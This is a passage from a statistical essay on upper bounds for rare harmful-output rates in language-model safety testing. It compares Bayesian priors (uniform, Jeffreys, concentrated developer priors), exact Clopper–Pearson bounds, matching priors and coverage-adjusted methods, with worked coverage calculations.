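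Researchers often check a statistical method by choosing true values, simulating data from them and counting how often the method's intervals contain the true values. If they draw the true values from the method's own prior, the theorem already determines the result. A developer could replace Beta(1, 9,999) with Beta(1, 999,999), which would lower the bound after 1,000 clean tests to 0.0003%, and the simulated coverage would still be 95%.

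Such simulations help find errors in computation. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, describe the standard version, simulation-based calibration checking. It draws parameters from the prior, simulates data, computes a posterior for each data set and records the true parameter's percentile in that posterior. If the computation is correct, every percentile is equally likely. In one demonstration, they deliberately made a posterior three times too narrow. The check exposed the error, and one of their correction methods estimated that the posterior needed widening by a factor of 3.08.

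But the check assumes that the prior is right. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains that Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only on average over the prior, not at any single parameter value. It adds that coverage tends to be too high when the true value is near the center of the prior, as with the developer's 100% coverage at 0.01%.

Drawing the true rates from the posterior concentrates the simulation on rates that the data support. But Cai and colleagues show that even a correct Bayesian calculation generally fails this test, so a poor result would not by itself show that the prior is bad. To find out how a bound behaves when the prior is wrong, researchers have to fix the true rate at values that matter to readers or draw it from a different distribution.

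This distinction affects how to read the most direct study of Bayesian intervals for language-model evaluations. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared several kinds of interval for small tests. In the main experiment, they drew 100 true success rates and simulated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). This made 80,000 data sets, and they repeated the whole procedure five times with different random seeds.

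The textbook interval, which relies on the central limit theorem, covered the true rate less often than it should. At 100 questions, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior stayed close to the nominal level at all four sizes, as did the Wilson interval, a frequentist alternative. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either method for small evaluations.

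However, they drew the 100 true rates from Beta(1, 1), the same uniform prior that the Bayesian intervals used. The theorem therefore guarantees the good average coverage of those intervals, as it would for any other prior used both to draw the rates and to compute the intervals. The textbook interval's shortfall is a real finding, because no theorem guarantees its average coverage. The main experiments on clustered questions and on comparisons between models also use true values drawn from the prior that the Bayesian analysis assumes.

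Bowyer and colleagues tested mismatches between the prior and the true rates in an appendix. They kept the uniform prior and drew the true rates from Beta(10, 10), Beta(100, 20) or Beta(20, 100), which have means of 50%, 83% and 17%. They also ran 3,000 simulations at each of the fixed rates 50%, 80% and 95%. The Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide when the true rates came from a distribution other than the prior, but the excess width shrank fairly quickly with more data.

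These results support a uniform prior for ordinary accuracy scores, but they provide little evidence about a prior like the developer's. The appendix pairs a vague uniform prior with true rates clustered in one region. The danger for the developer is that a concentrated prior favors a region that does not contain the true rate. The simulations also included almost no rates as low as typical harm rates. Only one draw in 1,000 from a uniform distribution is below 0.1%, and the most extreme fixed rate, 95% success, corresponds to 5% failure. Bowyer and colleagues warn that an informative prior gives the best coverage only if it reflects the true underlying distribution, which evaluators usually do not know.

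### Whether coverage is the right standard

Many Bayesian statisticians would object that these calculations don't address what the developer wants to know, which is what harm rates are plausible given one model and the one sample actually drawn from it. Coverage also depends on samples that the developer might have seen but did not. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014) says that coverage is irrelevant to a purely Bayesian approach, because "only the actual measurements matter".

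That paper supports the objection with an example from physics. A detector is expected to record nine background events in a year but records only five events in total. The standard frequentist 90% upper limit on the signal is 0.27 events a year, while a Bayesian limit with a uniform prior is 3.88. If the detector runs for a second year and the background returns to normal, the frequentist limit rises to 1.06 events a year, despite twice as much data. The first limit was low only because the background happened to be low. The method has its stated coverage over many repetitions, but this particular limit is a poor guide to the signal.

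The paradox depends on the background. The running example has no background, and more clean tests always lower its exact bound. The detector example still shows that good coverage alone does not make a bound informative about the observed sample, as Heinrich and colleagues also note.

Winkler and colleagues make a more practical case for informative priors when the count is zero. One of their arguments is that supposedly neutral priors give different upper bounds. In the example of 167 patients with no serious reactions, Beta(a, a) priors with a between 0 and 1 gave bounds from almost zero to 1.8%. These priors also put half their weight on risks above 50%, which no radiologist would believe.

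They also argue that a deliberately high estimate can lead to a less cautious decision. The daughter of one of the paper's authors was the first newborn to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affected about one baby in 250,000. Using the rule of three's upper bound for the false-positive rate, 3/13,000, the probability that she had the disorder was just under 2%. Using the posterior mean from an informative Beta(1, 999) prior, 1/14,000, it was 5.3%, so the higher estimate of the false-positive rate made the disorder look about a third as likely.

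A developer can make a similar mistake when replacing one model with another. Suppose long use has established that the old model's harm rate is 0.1%, and the new model has completed 1,000 tests without a harmful output. If the developer compares 0.1% with the new model's exact bound of 0.299%, the old model looks safer, although the evidence gives no reason to prefer it. To choose between them, the developer needs a whole distribution of plausible rates for the new model, which a sensible prior helps to provide.

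In *Comments by Browne and Eddings and Reply* (2002), both commenters criticized the paper. Browne wanted a better simple formula for readers who reject priors. Eddings proposed reporting the likelihood, the probability of the observed result at each possible rate, so that readers could draw their own conclusions. Readers can then list every rate whose likelihood is at least 1/k of the highest. For a clean sample, the upper end of that range is 1 − k^(−1/n), which equals the exact 95% bound when k = 20.

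Winkler agreed that researchers should report the likelihood, but replied that people need a posterior probability to make decisions and that many readers cannot calculate one. Winkler therefore argued that researchers should "take a stand on the prior", report the posterior and show how other reasonable priors would change it. In the running example, comparing priors would show how much of the low bound comes from the prior.

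The argument for candor assumes that the person who chooses the prior wants an accurate answer. In the screening case, the baby's father helped to choose it with advice from medical experts, and he had good reason to get it right. A developer who publishes a safety bound has an incentive to make it low, because a low bound helps to sell the model or gain approval for it, while other people may suffer the harm if the bound is false. The developer can also lower the bound without running more tests, by choosing a larger b. *Don't Pass@k* supports the reuse of earlier evidence "when justified", but a reader who sees only the final bound cannot judge whether the reuse was justified.

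Even an honest developer can choose a prior that is too concentrated. Berger (2022), in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*, says this often happens with priors based on personal judgment unless people take considerable care. Berger imagines a program that helps users choose priors and reports intervals with an average confidence of 90%, of which only 70% contain the true value. Berger argues that something would be very wrong with such a program, even from a Bayesian point of view.

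Berger's standard is that a method's reported accuracy should match its actual accuracy across many different real problems, rather than imaginary repetitions of one test. Neyman cared about coverage for the same reason. A regulator who reads safety reports on many models can apply this standard directly. The developer's bound would meet it if real harm rates followed the developer's prior, but the regulator can't know whether they do for new models. If every bound has at least 95% coverage at every rate, the regulator doesn't need to know. Berger shows that at least 95% of the bounds will then be correct in the long run, whatever the true rates are and however much the problems differ.

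Coverage at each rate also matters because the bound fails mostly for the more harmful models. Suppose a regulator approves any model with a 95% upper bound below 0.05%. Under the developer's prior, a model passes if 1,000 tests produce no more than one harmful output. A model with a harm rate of 0.01% passes 99.5% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time. With the exact bound, neither model could pass, because even zero harmful outputs in 1,000 tests gives an upper bound of 0.299%. Rejecting the first model is a real drawback, since its rate is well within the limit, but the exact bound correctly reflects that 1,000 tests cannot reliably tell the two models apart.

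The developer can reasonably use an informative prior for internal decisions, where the people who choose it also answer for the results. A published 95% bound needs good coverage at the rates its readers worry about, because they did not choose the prior and may not share it. A Bayesian bound could still meet this standard if the developer finds a prior that gives good coverage. Wasserman (2006), in *Frequentist Bayes is Objective*, argues that Bayesian procedures with good frequentist properties are objective. Heinrich and colleagues caution that, except in a handful of special cases, no prior can hold both credibility and coverage constant.

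## Probability-matching priors and why they fall short near zero

Welch and Peers (1963) looked for a prior whose credible upper bounds have close to nominal coverage at every true value, with an error that shrinks quickly as the sample grows. Statisticians call this a probability-matching prior. For a proportion, it is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which gives a bound of 0.192% in the running example. But if the true harm rate is just above 0.192%, the Jeffreys bound holds in only about 85% of samples. With more tests, this drop in coverage occurs at a lower harm rate but is just as large.

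### Where the Jeffreys prior comes from

In one simple case, Bayesian and frequentist bounds agree exactly. Suppose n measurements come from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation 1, and the prior gives every value of μ the same weight. The posterior is then normal, centered on the sample average with standard deviation 1/√n, so the 95% credible upper bound is the average plus 1.645/√n. This bound is below μ only when the average is more than 1.645/√n below μ, which happens in 5% of samples, so coverage is 95% at every μ.

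This works because the prior is flat and the measurements are equally precise at every μ. A proportion lacks the second property, since the standard deviation of the observed share is √(θ(1 − θ)/n), which shrinks as θ approaches zero. Ghosh (2011), in *Objective Priors*, restores equal precision by changing the scale. The change uses the Fisher information I(θ), a measure of how much one observation reveals about the parameter. For a single test it is 1/(θ(1 − θ)). Let g(θ) be a function whose slope is √I(θ), which for a proportion is 2 arcsin √θ. An estimate of g has a standard deviation of about 1/√n whatever θ is, so a flat prior on g imitates the normal case. Converting that flat prior back to θ gives

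π(θ) ∝ √I(θ) = θ^(−½) (1 − θ)^(−½)

This is the Jeffreys prior.

The argument so far doesn't show how small the error is. Almost any smooth prior has coverage that approaches the nominal level, with an error of order 1/√n, because the data eventually outweigh it. The advantage of the Jeffreys prior shows up in the size of that error. If a prior slopes upward on the g scale, it raises the bound and increases coverage, and if it slopes downward, it does the opposite. At the 95% level the result is

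C(θ) ≈ 0.95 + (0.103/√n) · (1/π(θ)) · d/dθ [π(θ)/√I(θ)]

where 0.103 is the height of the standard normal curve at 1.645. The correction is zero at every θ only if π(θ) is proportional to √I(θ). Ghosh cites a formal proof, by Datta and Mukerjee, that the Jeffreys prior is the only one that meets this condition when there is a single unknown parameter.

We can test the formula on the developer's prior, Beta(1, 9,999), which slopes steeply downward. At a true rate of 0.1%, the formula predicts that coverage will be 3.1 percentage points too low after a million tests and 0.9 points too low after 12 million. The exact calculations gave coverage of 91% and 94%, so the formula slightly underestimates the shortfall at a million tests and is accurate at 12 million.

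### Two orders of matching

A prior is first-order matching if its coverage error is of order 1/n, and second-order matching if the error is of order n^(−3/2). The names can be confusing because Staicu and Reid (2008), in *On probability matching priors*, describe first-order matching as agreement "to a second order of approximation", where the first order is the ordinary normal approximation.

DiCiccio, Kuffner and Young (2015), in *Objective Bayes, Conditional Inference and the Signed Root Likelihood Ratio Statistic*, explain both orders of matching with one statistic, which measures how far a proposed parameter value lies from the best-fitting one. A Bayesian treats the data as fixed and the parameter as uncertain, while a frequentist does the reverse. The prior is first-order matching if the statistic has nearly the same mean under both treatments, and second-order matching if its variance,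 after a correction for the mean, also agrees closely enough.

These results assume independent observations, a smooth likelihood and a smooth prior. DiCiccio and colleagues also assume continuously distributed data, which rules out counts. The approximations also require the true value to lie well inside its possible range, but a rare harm rate is close to zero, the lower end of that range.

No second-order matching prior exists for a proportion, even if we ignore that counts are discrete. Ghosh shows that such a prior requires a measure of skewness to be the same at every parameter value. For one test with harm rate θ, this measure is (1 − 2θ)/√(θ(1 − θ)). It is zero at a rate of 50%, 2.7 at 10% and about 32 at 0.1%, so the condition fails most severely at the low rates typical of rare harms.

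First-order matching can also fail when there are several unknown parameters. In one of Ghosh's examples, many groups of k measurements have different means but the same variance. Under the joint Jeffreys prior, the variance estimate converges to (k − 1)/k of the true value as the number of groups grows. With two measurements per group, that limit is half the true variance. The 100 prompts with separate Jeffreys priors had a similar problem, because small effects of the prior on each prompt added up to a large error in the average.

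### What counting does to the result

Like the coverage of the developer's bound, the coverage of the Jeffreys bound jumps as the true rate changes. It drops by the probability of exactly x harmful outputs whenever the true rate rises past the bound for a count of x. In large samples, that count is about 1.645 standard deviations below the expected count, and its probability is about 0.103/√(nθ(1 − θ)). If the expected number of harmful outputs is 100, each drop is about one percentage point.

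The drops shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the same order as the error that the Jeffreys prior was meant to remove. With continuous data, the Jeffreys prior reduces the error from order 1/√n to order 1/n. With counts, it removes only the steady part of the 1/√n error, so coverage swings above and below 95% by similar amounts. *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (Cousins, Hymes and Tucker, 2009) shows this pattern for ten trials and a nominal level of 68.27%. Brown and colleagues point out that any method that does not add randomness of its own will have noticeable swings.

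Rousseau, in *Coverage properties of one-sided intervals in the discrete case*, found no higher-order formula for the coverage of one-sided credible bounds on discrete data. Rousseau also studied a continuity correction based on uniform random numbers, which makes it possible to identify matching priors again. With this correction, however, two developers with identical results can report different bounds. In the simplest randomized version of the exact bound, a clean sample of 1,000 could give any figure from zero to 0.299%, depending on the random draw. A regulator is unlikely to accept a safety figure that depends partly on such a draw.

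The Jeffreys prior's good reputation comes largely from two-sided intervals. Brown and colleagues recommend it for samples of 40 or fewer, partly because its average coverage is close to nominal. Cousins and colleagues repeat an observation by the statistician Tony Cai that some methods work well for two-sided intervals only because the errors at the two ends cancel. An upper bound has only one end, so its errors cannot cancel in this way. Brown and colleagues also note that, for one-sided intervals, the error from skewness can exceed the error from the discreteness of the counts.

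In *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, Liu and Kott tested one-sided 95% bounds with samples of 30. The Jeffreys bounds performed well for proportions between 20% and 80% but had large drops in coverage near 0% and 100%. Two methods designed to correct for skewness, one by Cai and one by Kott and Liu, did better near these extremes, but their coverage still fell as low as 88% and 90.1%.

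### The same dip at every sample size

Larger samples help if the true rate stays fixed while n grows, because the expected number of harmful outputs, nθ, grows too. But a developer who wants to support ever lower bounds is interested in ever lower rates. If θ falls as fast as n rises, nθ stays at some fixed value λ, and the count follows approximately a Poisson distribution:

P(X = x) ≈ e^(−λ) λ^x / x!

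How skewed the count is, and how coarse its steps are, depends only on its mean, λ. When λ is two, both are the same for 1,000 tests as for a million.

The Jeffreys bound scales in the same way. After a clean sample it is about 1.92/n, because the posterior for nθ is close to a fixed distribution whose 95% quantile is 1.92. If the true rate is just above 1.92/n, the bound falls below the true rate whenever the sample is clean, which has probability e^(−1.92), or 14.7%. Coverage is therefore about 85%. This happens just above 0.192% in the running example, and just above 1.92 in a million with a million tests. Even with 30 tests, coverage at this point is 85.1%.

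Later drops are smaller. The table gives the coverage of the Jeffreys bound immediately before and after some of them, using the Poisson approximation.

| Count whose bound the true rate passes | Expected harmful outputs at that rate | Coverage just below | Coverage just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.92 | 100% | 85.3% |
| 1 | 3.91 | 98.0% | 90.1% |
| 2 | 5.54 | 97.4% | 91.4% |
| 3 | 7.03 | 97.1% | 92.0% |
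| 9 | 15.1 | 96.4% | 93.2% |
| 99 | 116.5 | 95.5% | 94.5% |

In the last rows, coverage varies by about half a point either side of 95%, as the matching theory predicts. Coverage stays within one point of 95% only when the expected number of harmful outputs is about 40 or more. At a true rate of 0.01%, that takes roughly 400,000 tests. A sample that large is practically certain to contain a harmful output, so the theory offers no assurance for samples with none, where developers most need a bound.

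At any fixed rate above zero, coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows, but its swings shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, not 1/n as they would with continuous data. The sample size needed to make the swings small grows without limit as the rate approaches zero. Brown and colleagues prove a related result for the textbook interval, which many textbooks allow if the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5, or at least 10. Even as the sample size goes to infinity, the lowest coverage of a 95% interval is no more than 87.5% under the first rule and 92.6% under the second, because the counts in the worst cases follow a Poisson distribution.

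Average coverage barely reflects the dip. In the running example, the Jeffreys bound's first stretch of low coverage runs from 0.192% to 0.299%. That range gets about 0.1% of the weight if all rates from 0 to 100% count equally, and 0.7% if they are weighted by the Jeffreys prior. Cousins and colleagues object to such averages on principle, because in the frequentist view the true rate is one fixed number. A developer whose model has a harm rate of 0.2% would get a Jeffreys bound below the true rate in 13.5% of samples, whatever the average coverage over other rates.

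To repair the dip in coverage, Brown and colleagues replace the Jeffreys upper limit with the exact limit when the count is zero, where they find the Jeffreys limit too small. For the one-sided bound in the running example, this would raise the limit from 0.192% to 0.299%. Coverage would then stay at or above 95% up to a rate of about 0.39%, where the bound for one harmful output falls below the true rate and coverage drops to 90%. The repair works better for the two-sided intervals they studied, whose upper limits are higher at the same nominal level.

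Another prior from the same literature has worse coverage near zero. Ghosh describes a method that chooses the prior to maximize a particular measure of distance between the prior and the posterior. For a proportion, this gives Beta(¼, ¼). After a sample with no harmful outputs, that prior's 95% upper bound is about 1.21/n, and coverage is about 70% for true rates just above that bound. Priors of this kind are often called "objective" because a formal rule selects them, but the rule doesn't guarantee coverage near zero.

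### Why the uniform prior does better

The uniform prior is not a matching prior, yet its upper bounds are far more reliable at low rates. After 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.299%, and coverage at rates just above that bound is 94.985%. Wang's *Exact confidence coefficients of confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* shows that, under certain assumptions, coverage is lowest at one of the interval's possible endpoints, so only those rates need to be checked. For the uniform prior's bounds, this check shows that coverage is at least 94.97% at every rate up to 1%.

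The result is so close to 95% because the uniform prior's bound after n tests is the exact bound for n + 1 tests with the same number of harmful outputs. The developer is in effect claiming one harmless test that never took place. Just above the bound for a count of x, that extra test reduces coverage below 95% by

θ · P(X = x)

For a clean sample in the running example, the loss is 0.003 × 0.05, or 0.015 percentage points. It is small because one more test would almost certainly have produced a harmless output.

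The uniform prior adds half a harmful output more than the Jeffreys prior, which raises average coverage in large samples by about half the height of one drop. Coverage under the Jeffreys prior swings around 95%, so this increase puts the bottom of each swing almost exactly at 95%. Coverage under the uniform prior is therefore above 95% almost everywhere else, and it is 100% at every rate below 0.299%.

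Coverage averaged over the uniform prior must be 95%, so the excess at low rates is balanced by a shortfall at high rates. If 99.9% of a model's outputs were harmful, the uniform bound from 1,000 tests would hold only 92% of the time. This hardly matters for upper bounds on rare harms, but the same prior would give unreliable lower bounds on a very small harm rate, because a lower bound on the rate of harmful outputs is equivalent to an upper bound on the rate of harmless ones.

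### Priors that match exactly

Duanmu, Roy and Smith (2020), in *Existence of Matching Priors on Compact Spaces*, use a stricter definition than one that requires only a small coverage error. A prior matches if its 95% credible regions have exactly 95% posterior probability and at least 95% coverage at every parameter value. Many statisticians had thought matching priors were rare outside highly symmetric problems. Duanmu and colleagues prove that such priors exist whenever the set of possible parameter values is compact, as the range from 0 to 1 is, and the credible region changes continuously with the data and the prior.

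Most standard credible regions, including quantile-based ones, fail the continuity condition because a small change in the prior can change the region abruptly. Duanmu and colleagues therefore blur the edges slightly, so that a value near the edge is included with some probability between 0 and 1. They prove that, for a single test with two possible outcomes, matching priors exist for regions as close as desired to one standard type, at any level above 80%.

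Exact matching priors also exist without blurring for very small samples. For one test at the 95% level, the prior puts half its weight on a rate of 5% and half on a rate of 95%. A harmless result gives the region from 0 to 95%, and a harmful one gives the region from 5% to 100%. For two tests, the prior puts its weight on rates of 2.5%, 22.4%, 77.6% and 97.5%. With three or more tests, the matching prior is no longer unique.

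The theorem on average coverage explains why these priors look strange. If a prior gives every bound exactly 95% posterior probability, coverage averaged over that prior is 95%. If coverage is also at least 95% everywhere, it must be exactly 95% wherever the prior puts any weight. With count data and no added randomness, coverage equals 95% only at isolated rates, because it rises or falls between jumps. The prior must therefore put all its weight on isolated rates, which rules out every beta prior, including the uniform and Jeffreys priors.

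The small examples also do not improve on the one-sided exact bound for a clean sample. Their regions end at the same values, 95% after one harmless test and 77.6% after two. The construction does not extend to realistic sample sizes because it requires α^(1/n) to be less than ½, which at the 95% level holds only up to four tests.

For larger problems, Duanmu and colleagues searched numerically, starting from a uniform prior and adjusting it repeatedly. With one test, 25 rounds produced coverage of about 94.9%. With two to four tests, coverage came within one percentage point of the target, but five tests needed more rounds, and numerical difficulties grew with the number of tests. They leave open how to find matching priors efficiently. Even if a search succeeds, the resulting prior satisfies a mathematical condition but may not reflect anyone's beliefs about real harm rates.

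### No place for the developer's knowledge

The Jeffreys prior depends only on the Fisher information, and therefore only on how the data are collected. It is the same for a developer with extensive results from an earlier model and for one with none. But it changes if a developer decides to keep testing until the r-th harmful output appears, instead of fixing the number of tests. The Fisher information is then r/(θ²(1 − θ)), and the Jeffreys prior becomes proportional to θ^(−1)(1 − θ)^(−½). This favors low rates more strongly, although the developer has learned nothing new about the model.

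*Discussion of "Objective Priors"* (2011), a comment on Ghosh's paper, argues that a good rule for choosing default priors should favor a well-calibrated subjective prior whenever one is available. It says that probability matching does this in a sense, because matching priors and well-calibrated subjective priors both give regions that are calibrated over repeated use. But a subjective prior's regions are calibrated only on average over true rates drawn from that prior. Matching requires approximately correct coverage at each rate separately, and the developer's prior gives almost no coverage when the true rate is 0.1%.

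The first-order matching prior is unique, so a developer who adds information to it loses the matching property. Evidence from an earlier model might justify a prior centered on 0.01%, but a developer who uses the Jeffreys prior has to ignore that evidence. After 1,000 clean tests, the Jeffreys prior gives an upper bound of 0.192%, about seven times the 0.027% from the developer's own prior. Any other model with the same test results would get the same Jeffreys bound.

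## Adjusting a Bayesian bound until it covers at every rate

A developer whose Bayesian bound falls below the true harm rate too often can try to fix it by changing the prior, raising the stated level or accepting a weaker kind of coverage. In the running example, only accepting weaker coverage can bring the bound below 0.299%, because any method with at least 95% coverage at every harm rate must give a bound of 0.299% or more after 1,000 clean tests, whatever prior it uses.

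### The lowest bound a clean sample can support

Let U(0) be the bound that a method reports after n tests with no harmful output. Suppose U(0) is lower than 1 − α^(1/n), and pick a true rate θ between these two values. The probability of a clean sample is (1 − θ)^n. It equals α when θ is 1 − α^(1/n), and it is larger at any lower rate, so here

(1 − θ)^n > α

Every clean sample produces the bound U(0), which is below θ. The bound therefore fails with a probability greater than α, and coverage at θ is below 1 − α, no matter what the method reports for other counts. A method with coverage of at least 1 − α at every rate must have

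U(0) ≥ 1 − α^(1/n)

For example, suppose a developer wants to report an upper bound of 0.1% after 1,000 tests with no harmful outputs. If the true rate is slightly above 0.1%, 37% of 1,000-test samples will have no harmful outputs and give a bound below the true rate, so coverage at that rate cannot exceed 63%.

The proof assumes only that the same results always produce the same bound, so it doesn't apply to methods that add a random draw, such as the randomized exact bound.

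The limit also applies to the upper end of a two-sided interval. Agresti and Min (2001), in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, list four kinds of 95% interval with guaranteed coverage for samples of ten. When the count is zero, their upper ends are 26.7%, 28.3%, 30.0% and 30.8%, all above the limit of 25.9% for ten tests. The highest belongs to the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which allows at most a 2.5% chance that its upper end falls below the true rate. A one-sided upper bound can allow the full 5%, because falling below the true rate is the only way it can fail.

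For counts above zero, the proof also requires that the bound never falls as the count rises. If U(x) is below the exact bound for x harmful outputs, then at any rate between the two, every count up to x gives a bound below that rate, and the total probability of those counts is above α. The exact bound is therefore the lowest at every count, not just on average. *On construction of the smallest one-sided confidence interval* (Wang, 2010) uses the same kind of contradiction for the difference between two proportions, and credits the result for a single proportion to Bol'shev (1965) and an earlier paper by Wang. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (2022) also calls the exact bound optimal for independent trials with the same probability.

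### Ways around the limit

The proof requires that rates between U(0) and 0.299% are possible. If a developer knows for certain that the harm rate cannot exceed some lower ceiling, the bound only has to cover rates up to that ceiling and can be set equal to it. But the same proof shows that it cannot be set any lower. With a ceiling of 0.05%, the lowest covering bound is 0.05% before testing and still 0.05% after 1,000 clean tests. It starts to fall only after about 5,990 clean tests. If the ceiling is a statistical estimate, the stated level must also account for the chance that the estimate is wrong.

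More tests lower the limit directly. To support its bound of 0.027% without a prior, the developer would have to run 10,999 tests and find no harmful outputs.

Otherwise, the developer has to give up the guarantee that coverage is at least 95% at every rate. Two weaker guarantees are common in the literature: that coverage averages at least 95% over some range of rates, or that it stays close to 95% but may fall slightly above or below it.

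### The prior behind the exact bound

The exact bound is itself a Bayesian bound, though from an unusual prior. The beta update returns it when a = 1 and b = 0, so the prior is Beta(1, 0), with a density proportional to

1/(1 − θ)

This density rises so steeply near 100% that the area under it is infinite, so no scaling can make its total probability one. Statisticians call such a prior improper. The posterior is still a proper probability distribution once the tests include at least one harmless output. After 1,000 clean tests, the posterior probability that the rate exceeds u is (1 − u)^1000, which equals 5% at u = 0.299%.

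The exact bound's coverage is above 95% at almost every rate and never below it. No bound from an ordinary continuous prior can achieve this, because its coverage averaged over the prior must be exactly 95%, so any excess at some rates requires a shortfall at others. This theorem does not apply to the exact bound, because its prior has infinite area and coverage cannot be averaged over it.

The prior's strange shape near 100% hardly matters for rare harms. Its density changes by only about 1% between rates of 0 and 1%, so it is nearly flat there, which is why the uniform prior gives a bound so close to the exact one. Thulin describes the two-sided exact interval as essentially the uniform-prior interval with the prior information removed. The exact interval's lower end corresponds to a different prior, Beta(0, 1), so no single prior produces both ends.

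Changing the prior can therefore guarantee coverage, but the prior that does so contains none of the developer's evidence. Beta(1, 0) adds no harmless tests to the record, and each harmless test the developer adds lowers the bound for a clean sample further below the limit required for coverage.

### Raising the stated level

A developer could instead keep the prior and report a higher quantile of the posterior. To cover at every rate, the bound for a clean sample must be at least 0.299%. With the Jeffreys prior, the posterior probability that the rate is below 0.299% is about 98.6%, so the developer would compute a 98.6% credible bound and report it as a 95% bound. That level is also high enough for samples that contain harmful outputs, as long as harm is rare, and it removes the dip to 85% coverage at rates just above the ordinary Jeffreys bound.

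However, the repaired bound is looser than the exact one, and the difference grows with the number of harmful outputs. In a sample of 1,000, the repaired bound is 0.302% with no harmful outputs, 0.53% with one (compared with 0.47% for the exact bound), and 0.88% with three (compared with 0.77%). It is looser because the same level has to be high enough for every count. A clean sample needs the highest level, while one harmful output would need only 97.7% and larger counts even less.

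Thulin finds the same for two-sided intervals. With 1,000 to 1,500 observations, the Jeffreys interval needs a level of about 96% to cover at least 95% of the time. For a proportion near one half, the exact interval needs about 186 fewer observations than the adjusted Jeffreys interval to reach an expected length of 0.04.

The uniform prior needs almost no adjustment. A level of 95.04% is enough for every harm rate up to 1%.

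For the developer's prior, the adjustment is absurd. After a clean sample, the posterior probability of a rate above 0.299% is

0.05^(10.999) ≈ 4.9 × 10^(−15)

so the level would have to be above 1 − 5 × 10^(−15). A more ordinary increase achieves little. At a level of 99.9%, the bound after a clean sample is 0.063%, and coverage at a true rate of 0.1% is 26%.

The extreme level is high enough only for a sample with no harmful outputs. One harmful output is less likely under this prior than none, and the probability left above the bound would have to be about 10^(−21). If the developer used the level this requires for both counts, the bound with no harmful outputs would rise to 0.44%, well above the exact bound. An informative prior can therefore give a higher bound than using no prior when the level is set high enough to guarantee coverage.

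The 95% label would also lose its Bayesian meaning, since the developer's posterior would put far more than 95% of its probability below the reported figure. A prior can influence a covering bound more sensibly if the method uses the ratio between the posterior and the prior instead of a posterior quantile. Even then, the bound cannot fall below 0.299% after a clean sample.

### Aiming at average coverage

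Many statisticians accept coverage below 95% at some rates if it reaches 95% on average. Thulin (2012), in *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, starts from the exact interval and lowers its level until this holds. The user first chooses a weight function f(θ) over the possible rates. The adjusted interval is the exact interval at level 1 − α′, where α′ solves

∫ C(θ; α′) f(θ) dθ = 1 − α

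and C(θ; α′) is the coverage of that interval at θ. A computer can find α′ by repeated halving, because average coverage falls steadily as α′ rises.

In one example, 4 of 96 vaccinated children caught influenza. The exact 95% interval for the risk runs from 1.2% to 10.3%. With a prior that gives equal weight to all risks from 0 to 100%, α′ is about 0.070, and the adjusted Bayesian interval is slightly narrower, from 1.3% to 9.8%. The adjustment gets smaller as the sample grows. For a nominal 95% interval, α′ is 0.177 with 5 observations and 0.063 with 200.

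Thulin adjusts two-sided intervals but notes that the method extends straightforwardly to one-sided ones. In the running example, equal weights lead to an exact bound at a level of about 94.5%. After a clean sample this bound is 0.289%, so the developer gains almost nothing.

Equal weights also do almost nothing to ensure coverage at the rates that matter here, because rates below 0.3% make up only 0.3% of the range and coverage there hardly affects the average. Suppose a developer reported a bound of zero after a clean sample and used the exact bound for every other count. At a true rate of 0.01%, the bound would be false in 90% of samples. Average coverage would fall only from about 95.5% to 95.4%, which is still above the nominal level.

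For proportions near 0 or 1, Thulin recommends weights that favor the ends of the range, such as Beta(½, ½). These put 3.5% of the weight on rates below 0.3%, which is better but still small. A developer could go further and use Beta(1, 9,999). The adjusted bound would then be the exact bound at a level of only 23%, and a clean sample would give 0.026%, almost the same as the developer's Bayesian bound. The adjusted bound depends on the weights as heavily as the Bayesian bound depends on the prior.

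The adjusted bound still has a known minimum coverage, because an exact bound at level 1 − α′ has at least that much coverage at every rate. With the developer's weights, the minimum is 23%. At a true rate of 0.1%, coverage is 26%, compared with 0.06% for the Bayesian bound, because the adjusted bound rises much faster once harmful outputs appear. Thulin warns that coverage may be bad at values far from those the prior information suggests, which are the values that most worry a reader of a safety report.

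A plain average causes other problems. Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly (2021), in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, looked for the shortest equal-tailed 90% intervals with sufficient average coverage. For ten trials, the best solution gave the same interval, from 34% to 66%, for every count from three to seven successes. They also tried dividing the range into equal parts and requiring sufficient average coverage in each. With few parts, different counts could still share an endpoint, and as the number of parts grew, the solution approached the exact interval.

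Garthwaite and colleagues propose averaging coverage over narrower ranges of the rate instead. They require the average coverage between each pair of neighboring drops in coverage to be at least the nominal level. An interval that meets this condition is "locally correct". They give an algorithm for finding the shortest such interval and have proved that the algorithm works for samples of up to 200.

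With 50 tests and no harmful output, their 95% upper bound is 4.3%, while the exact bound is 5.8%. Their method rules out reporting a bound of zero after a clean sample, because coverage between the first two drops would then be too low. But the average coverage still includes rates other than the model's true rate. If a model's true rate is just above 4.3%, the bound holds in only about 89% of samples, and higher coverage at a rate of 6% does not help that model's users.

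### Counting half of the observed result

The mid-P method changes the exact bound's definition in a simple way, by including only half the probability of the observed count:

P(X < x) + ½ P(X = x) = α

For a clean sample, this becomes ½(1 − θ)^n = 0.05, so the 95% bound is 1 − 0.10^(1/n), or about 2.30/n. In the running example it is 0.230%, the same as the exact 90% bound.

Halving the probability centers each drop in coverage on the nominal level. Coverage is 100% at harm rates just below 0.230%. Just above that rate, 10% of samples are clean and the bound fails in all of them, so coverage falls to 90%. Coverage next drops at about 0.41%, from 98.4% to 91.6%. Later drops are smaller, so 90% is the worst coverage at low harm rates.

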